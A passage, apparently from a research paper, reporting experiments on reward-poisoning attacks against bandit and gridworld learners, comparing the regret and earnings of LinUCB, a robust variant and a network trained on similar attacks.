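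These results are consistent with the finding that an attacker can steer low-regret bandits. In the online attacks on bandits, the attacker could intervene whenever the learner picked an arm other than the attacker's target. Here, at least 60 per cent of the rewards are unaltered on average, and a network that has seen similar attacks can learn to identify the unaltered ones. The attacker also aims only to lower the network's reward, not to promote a particular arm, so the tests provide little evidence about which arms an attacker could make the network choose.

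Standard robust algorithms made less effective use of the unpoisoned majority of the data than the trained network did. In a linear bandit with ten arms and two features, at the 40 per cent poisoning level, LinUCB had a regret of 37.7 and a robust version from Ding and colleagues had 37.5, even after tuning. The trained network's regret was 2.5, but it had the advantage of training on problems and attacks of the same kind.

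The benefit was smaller when actions also changed later states. In a grid with one goal worth 1 and another worth 2, the trained network earned 241 per episode under attack, and the standard one earned 215. A conventional reinforcement learner earned 237, but only after 100 episodes of practice in the same grid. Without an attack, the standard network earned 302 and the trained one 266.
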